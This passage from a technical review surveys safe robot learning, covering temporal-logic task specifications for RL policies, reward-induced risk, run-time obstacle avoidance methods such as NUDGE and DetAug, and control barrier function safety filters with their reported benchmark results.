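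So looking ahead matters when one step can spoil a later one, and otherwise the simpler method is hard to beat. Each of the three papers reports its own method as the best overall, partly on tasks its researchers designed. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) offers a common set of 19 environments, some with moving zones or a robot arm, to make comparisons fairer. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) uses human demonstrations instead of trial and error to teach a policy simple behaviours, which the system combines when it receives a formula.

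### The reward behind the formula

Users of DeepLTL never see a reward, but the reward used in training still determines how much risk the robot will take. Suppose a robot in ZoneEnv can take a safe route of 300 steps or a shorter one of 250 steps that may lead into a forbidden zone halfway. With the discount factor DeepLTL used for training in ZoneEnv, γ = 0.998, the safe route has a return of 0.998²⁹⁹ = 0.55. The short route has a return of 0.61 if it succeeds and −0.78 if it leads to a violation at step 125. Its expected return is therefore higher than the safe route's if the risk of a violation is below about 4 per cent.

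If the short route is the only one, setting out is better than standing still, which earns 0, when the chance of success exceeds 0.78/(0.61 + 0.78), or about 56 per cent. This is the indifference point from the driving audit. It is the same whether the forbidden zone is a wet floor or a stairwell, because every violation carries a penalty of 1.

Jackermeier and Abate acknowledge the bias towards faster routes. They describe an alternative, which they leave to future work to test, that discounts only visits to accepting states. This removes most of the bias but gives the robot no incentive to finish quickly. GenZ-LTL's constraint avoids the need to set a penalty for violations, but it relies on learned values and a learned multiplier, and the table shows that some violations still occur.

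### Writing the formula and detecting A, B and C

It is easy to write a formula that is slightly wrong. These three all look like the robot's instruction:

- **F A ∧ F B ∧ G ¬C** lets the robot visit the rooms in either order.
- **¬C U (A ∧ (¬C U B))** lets the robot enter C once it has reached B.
- **F(A ∧ F B) ∧ G ¬C**, the original, lets the robot visit B before A as long as it goes back to B afterwards. If it is carrying a parcel from A to B, that only wastes time. If B is a clean room that it may enter only after disinfection in A, the formula also needs ¬B U A.

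Longer instructions are harder to write correctly. One of StructLTL's test tasks is to pick up a crate and not put it down before reaching region B. The formula for this task has three "until" operators and uses its two propositions eight times. Jackermeier and Abate point to work that translates ordinary language into LTL automatically, but someone still has to check that the translation means what the user intended.

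A formula can also be correct but incomplete. F dock doesn't mention the vase, so it sends the robot from the first section straight through it. GenZ-LTL makes such an omission more serious because its simplified observations leave out readings for any region that the current subgoal doesn't mention. Even a policy that generally tends to avoid objects couldn't avoid a vase it has no readings for. Guo and colleagues warn that badly constructed specifications can lead to unsafe behaviour, and leave it to the user to design them well.

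All three methods also assume a known *labelling function*, a rule that lists the propositions true in each state. In a simulator, the rule can simply check the robot's coordinates. A real robot would need a way to detect each proposition, such as a camera and image-recognition software. If the software fails to detect that the robot has entered C, the automaton does not change state, and the run may count as a success. The same mistake during training would train the policy to treat C as harmless.

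Someone also has to decide what each proposition covers. The robot arm in SpecRLBench has two modes. In one, the propositions cover only the gripper, so a formula that forbids the green region still allows the rest of the arm to pass through it. In the other, the gripper and the arm have separate propositions, and the user must forbid both from entering the region. Propositions are also either true or false, so touching the edge of C violates the formula just as much as stopping in the middle.

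On the other hand, the user doesn't have to describe each region as a box, which RADT requires. If C moves or grows, the detector and the distance readings change with it and the formula stays the same. But DeepLTL has a fixed vocabulary, so adding a new kind of region requires retraining. GenZ-LTL can accept a new kind only if the robot senses it in the same way as the old ones, which rules out a proposition about speed, for example.

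### When the formula cannot be satisfied

Some formulas contradict themselves. For example, F A ∧ G ¬A requires the robot to visit A and never be in A, so the formula's automaton has no path to an accepting cycle. The search for such a path fails, and the system can reject the instruction before the robot moves.

An impossible task is harder to detect when the formula is logically consistent but the environment prevents the robot from satisfying it. In the row of five tiles, where the hazard on tile 2 separates the robot from its goal on tile 5, the automaton for ¬hazard U goal still has a path to success because it contains no map. DeepLTL would select that path and pursue it. Its training reward does rank the outcomes sensibly, since entering the hazard earns −1 and staying put earns 0. But the method has no mechanism for making the robot give up or for warning the user that the task is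 impossible.

GenZ-LTL sets a time limit for each subgoal, based on the longest time the trained policy took to reach any subgoal. If time runs out, the system marks the subgoal as impossible and tries another that would advance the formula, with the prohibitions still in force. If none is left, it stops and reports failure. Near a vase, this is much better than carrying on, as RADT usually does.

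Guo and colleagues tested this with an instruction to avoid yellow until the robot reached either magenta or a place where blue and green overlap. Blue and green didn't overlap but were closer than magenta, so the robot usually tried them first. With GenZ-LTL it then switched to magenta, while with the other methods it tended to get stuck. This instruction and all the formulas in the main tests had safe solutions, so the published violation rates don't show how often the robot would break a rule when obeying it meant failing the task.

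A reported failure doesn't prove that the task is impossible. The safe route may take longer than the time limit, or an earlier choice may have blocked it, as when entering a purple zone makes the green zones vanish. Guo and colleagues note that if the robot can restart in the same environment, it can try the possible sequences of subgoals one by one.

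## Obstacles given to trained robot policies at run time

Unlike RADT and the temporal-logic policies, most policies for robot arms were not trained with forbidden regions among their inputs. They imitate people who demonstrated a task in a clear workspace, so nothing in their training covers a box that someone later puts in the way.

Two papers from September 2026 add obstacle avoidance to trained robot policies without a reward function. NUDGE corrects a trained policy's planned motion while the robot is running. DetAug trains a policy on many detours and chooses among them when an obstacle appears. A safety filter, an older alternative from control engineering, checks each action just before the robot carries it out.

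### NUDGE

These policies plan a *chunk*, a short sequence of future actions. They start from random numbers and refine them, typically in ten steps, into a chunk that resembles the demonstrations. Guo and Kavraki (2026), in *Zero-Shot Reactive Obstacle Avoidance for Generative Robot Policies*, intervene during the refinement. One control cycle of NUDGE works like this:

1. From a depth camera, the system builds a map that gives the distance from any point to the nearest obstacle.
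2. The policy begins refining a random chunk. At each step it predicts what the finished chunk will be.
3. The system converts that prediction into arm positions and covers the arm with imaginary spheres. Each sphere whose clearance is below a safety margin adds (margin − clearance)² to a collision cost.
4. The system shifts the chunk in the direction that lowers the cost fastest. A guidance strength sets the size of the shift, and the next refinement step starts from the shifted chunk.
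5. The robot carries out the first part of the finished chunk, and the cycle repeats with a new map.

With a margin of 5 cm, a sphere 3 cm from an obstacle has a shortfall of 2 cm and a sphere 1 cm away has a shortfall of 4 cm, so the second is pushed twice as hard. A sphere 6 cm away is outside the margin, so it is not pushed.

Guo and Kavraki first tested a simulated arm that had learned to slide its tip over the surface of an imaginary ball. The surface represents requirements that demonstrations teach implicitly, such as keeping a cup upright. They then put boxes in the arm's way and ran each method 200 times. In the table, success means reaching the goal without a collision, and all figures are percentages.

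| Method | Success | Reached goal | Runs with a collision | Steps near the surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 37.0 | 82.0 | 54.0 | 84.3 |
| NUDGE, strength 0.01 | 42.0 | 73.0 | 47.0 | 80.5 |
| NUDGE, strength 0.04 | 66.5 | 73.0 | 10.0 | 83.6 |
| NUDGE, strength 0.07 | 71.5 | 73.5 | 2.5 | 83.0 |
| Correcting the finished chunk | 25.0 | 29.0 | 14.5 | 56.4 |
| RAIL | 37.5 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 82.9 |

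A weak correction allows contact, as the second row shows. Forcing a motion away from what the policy learned also does harm, most clearly in the fifth row, where the system corrects a chunk only after the policy has finished it. The tip left the surface on nearly half the steps and rarely reached the goal. NUDGE avoids most of this harm because the remaining refinement steps can adapt the motion to the shift. But Guo and Kavraki report no strength above 0.07 for this task, so we can't tell from the table where a stronger correction would start to do harm. When a chunk might collide, RAIL, an earlier method, replaces it with a safe stopping motion. RAIL never hit a box, but it reached the goal less than half as often as the uncorrected policy.

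The next test ran π0.5, a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, on LIBERO-Object, a set of ten simulated pick-and-place tasks. Without obstacles, π0.5 succeeds 98.4 per cent of the time. Guo and Kavraki added one or three floating spheres and ran each method 100 times per condition. In this test, a run can count as a success despite a collision. OmniGuide also steers the policy as it runs, but checks only five points near the gripper.

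| Method | One sphere: success (%) | Steps in contact (%) | Three spheres: success (%) | Steps in contact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 30 | 13.2 | 4 | 38.3 |
| OmniGuide | 30 | 12.5 | 7 | 33.6 |
| NUDGE | 44 | 2.3 | 13 | 14.0 |
| RAIL | 1 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 |

NUDGE did best, but even with it, a single sphere cut the policy's successes by more than half. When the task was picking up cheese, NUDGE raised the success rate from 40 to 60 per cent, but also raised contact from 6.6 to 9.7 per cent of steps. With three spheres, a grasp without a collision may sometimes be impossible. Like the parked car, RAIL mostly avoided hazards without completing the task. Its backup motions took up about four fifths of all steps and could not complete a grasp and a placement.

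On a real UR5 arm, an experimenter kept moving a foam pool noodle through the workspace while the robot put cubes into a container. NUDGE completed 62 of 82 trials without touching the noodle or the container. Guo and Kavraki attribute only six of the failures to NUDGE and most of the rest to poor grasping or placement. Without NUDGE's corrections, the policy completed 3 of 18 trials and collided in 13. The noodle's motion varied between trials, but the gap in success rates is too large for that to explain much of it.

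The designer still sets the margin and the strength. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best strength for the ball was 0.07, while Guo and Kavraki used 0.85 for LIBERO, so a good strength for one policy is a poor guide to the right strength for another. Guo and Kavraki leave a formal safety guarantee to future work.

### DetAug

NUDGE can struggle when the only safe route is a large detour, because the policy has never produced one. *DetAug* (O'Mahoney, Zoellner and Havoutis, 2026) adds detours to the training data. It keeps the parts of each demonstration around a grasp or release and replaces the movements between them with random circular arcs. It labels each arc with two numbers for its size and direction, and the policy learns to produce the arc that matches the label. Unlike RADT's relabelling, which invents avoid regions, these labels describe only the robot's own path.

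One control cycle in simulation has four steps:

1. The system draws 32 sets of labels at random.
2. The policy plans a 50-step chunk for each set, starting from the robot's current state.
3. The system scores each chunk by how far the robot would penetrate the obstacle.
4. The robot carries out the first ten actions of the chunk with the lowest score. Then the system draws new labels.

When the system kept its first choice of label throughout a run, collision-free success roughly halved.

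The score ignores clearance, so a path that misses the obstacle by a millimetre scores as well as one that misses it by 10 cm. O'Mahoney and colleagues tried including clearance in the score, but the robot then took needlessly roundabout paths and often failed the task. They therefore gave up a safety margin so that the robot would complete more tasks.

They also chose the range of arcs by hand. In simulation, arcs covered 0.3 to 1.7 half-circles. For two points 40 cm apart, the smallest arc bulges about 5 cm from the straight line and a half-circle bulges 20 cm. On the real robot they narrowed the range, so the largest arc between the same points bulges about 28 cm. An obstacle that needs a wider detour is outside the policy's training.

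DetAug was tested on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark that Hu, Liu and colleagues introduced in *VLSA* (2025). It adds everyday objects as obstacles to 16 simulated tasks, either near the target or in the arm's path, for a total of 1,600 runs. The table compares DetAug with three other methods. CAPE steers the rest of a plan away from obstacles, AEGIS is the safety filter that Hu and colleagues published with the benchmark, and DemoGen trains a policy on detours around synthetic obstacles and gives it the obstacles' shapes as input.

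| Method | Task completed without a collision (%) | Task completed, collisions allowed (%) | Runs without a collision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetAug | 52.2 | 67.6 | 65.4 |
| CAPE | 30.6 | 36.0 | 74.7 |
| AEGIS | 26.6 | 35.9 | 64.2 |
| DemoGen | 20.3 | 54.9 | 26.3 |

CAPE collided in fewer runs than DetAug but completed about half as many tasks, often because it ran out of time. DetAug still collided in about a third of its runs.

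The comparison has two weaknesses. O'Mahoney and colleagues left out about a fifth of the tasks, on which every method scored close to zero, and they used a small policy that reads exact positions from the simulator. When Hu and colleagues ran AEGIS on π0.5, it completed 67.5 per cent of tasks with collisions allowed, against 35.9 per cent in O'Mahoney and colleagues' comparison, although its rate of collision-free runs was similar (68.9 per cent). A correction may therefore reduce task completion less when the underlying policy recovers from it better.

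A fairer test compared choosing with steering, using the same policy and collision cost for both. On one of the benchmark's four groups of tasks, steering down the gradient of the cost gave a collision-free success rate 26 percentage points below DetAug's. Neither this test nor the benchmark comparison included NUDGE itself.

On a real arm with four kinds of obstacle, DetAug succeeded in 35 of 40 runs, only three more than DemoGen. CAPE succeeded in 14 and AEGIS in 12. Both performed poorly when the arm had to make a large detour, and their corrections also disturbed the grasp, which DetAug's training does not alter.

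### Filters based on control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* h measures how safe a state is. It is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and in every state some action must be able to satisfy the condition

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition limits how fast the robot may use up its safety. Suppose h is the distance to a wall in metres and α(h) = h. At 2 m, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second, at half a metre it may approach at up to 0.5, and at the wall it may not approach at all.

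A safety filter takes the policy's action u_π and solves

minimise ‖u − u_π‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

A safety filter leaves the policy's action unchanged if it meets its safety condition, and otherwise replaces it with the closest action that does. In *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a barely trained driving policy averaged between 7 and 28.6 collisions per scenario in four simulated traffic scenarios, and adding a safety filter prevented them all.

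To apply the condition, the filter needs a model of how each action changes h. In *Guided by Guardrails*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025) used a simple model that treats a four-wheeled robot as a point that moves the way it faces at speed v and turns at rate ω. Turning doesn't immediately change the robot's distance from an obstacle, so they measured the distance from a spot slightly ahead of it, which moves when the robot turns. The filter also needs the obstacle's position, which they assumed was known.

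Two hand-set numbers shape the filter's behaviour. The first is the safe distance between the centres of the robot and the obstacle, set at 45 cm. Each has a radius of 20 cm, which leaves a gap of 5 cm. The second is the weight on changes of speed relative to changes of turning rate, set at 500. Slowing by 0.1 metres per second counts as 5, while switching from a full left turn to a full right turn counts as about 2, so the filter tends to steer rather than slow down. Guerrier and colleagues also switched the filter on only once the robot was inside the safe distance, so the gap was already less than 5 cm when the filter acted.

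### Training with a filter

Guerrier and colleagues trained the robot in simulation with a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and −10 for hitting the obstacle. A collision didn't end the run, so penalties could accumulate. With ordinary training, the robot didn't learn to reach the goal. With the filter active, it learned to reach the goal but not to avoid the obstacle, and when they removed the filter, it drove straight through the obstacle. When they trained the robot without the filter but penalized it for departing from the filter's suggested action, it learned neither skill.

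The version that worked blended the filter's action with the policy's and reduced the filter's share to zero over five million steps. The robot learned to reach the goal, then to avoid the obstacle, and could recover after a collision. The behaviour carried over to the real robot.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, found the same dependence in a larger navigation test. A policy trained only with a filter succeeded in 98.8 per cent of runs with the filter on and 38.7 per cent with it off. *DODGER* (2026) suggests this is likely because the training experience comes from the filtered actions rather than the policy's own. When Yang and colleagues also penalised the policy for needing correction, it succeeded in 92.7 per cent of runs with the filter off. The penalty alone achieved 91.9 per cent, far better than Guerrier and colleagues achieved with theirs. But Yang and colleagues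 also rewarded progress at every step, and doing without the filter at run time meant going back to a weighted sum of rewards, with seven terms and weights from 0.01 to 100.

### How a filter stops a robot short of its goal

The condition doesn't depend on the goal. Suppose the wheeled robot faces the centre of the obstacle and its goal is directly behind the obstacle. Turning moves the point ahead of the robot sideways, which at that instant doesn't change the point's distance from the obstacle. The robot can therefore satisfy the condition only by slowing down, and at the safe distance its permitted forward speed is zero. If the policy keeps commanding it straight ahead, the robot stays there forever. *Realtime Safety Control for Bipedal Robots to Avoid Multiple Obstacles* (2023) describes a walking robot that stops at an obstacle's edge in the same way.

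A robot can get stuck behind a flat wall even if it isn't exactly lined up with the goal. If a robot that can move in any direction is slightly to one side, the filter removes the part of its motion towards the wall, and the rest carries it back to the point opposite the goal. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) proved in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* that even a single round obstacle can create such a trap when the controller's measure of progress gives more weight to sideways distance. The trap is much like the point where Khatib's attraction and repulsion cancel.

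Xue and Figueroa (2025), in *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions*, add that a robot near a hollow obstacle can circle endlessly instead of stopping. They use an extra constraint to guide the robot along the obstacle's surface, and prove that the robot reaches the goal under stated assumptions, including accurate local information about the obstacles.

A filter can also push a robot into situations that were rare or absent in its policy's training. Hu and colleagues found that AEGIS sometimes lifted the arm to heights that were rare in training, where the policy behaved erratically and didn't recover. On the longest tasks, the filter lowered π0.5's success rate from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent. It also didn't prevent every collision, because its guarantee covers only the gripper and assumes that the system has identified the right obstacle and located it accurately. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance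 for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) reports later tests in which AEGIS's share of collision-free runs ranged from 32 to 100 per cent across eight scenarios from one group of tasks.

Sometimes no available action meets the condition. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a filter that is allowed to violate the condition but is penalised for doing so, which keeps the calculation solvable but brings back a penalty weight. In the wall example, suppose the policy always commands 1 metre per second towards the wall and h is now zero at the edge of a safety margin. If the penalty is p times the square of the violation, the robot comes to rest 1/p metres inside the margin. That is 10 cm at p = 10 and 1 cm at p = 100, so a 5 cm margin would prevent contact only at the higher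 weight.
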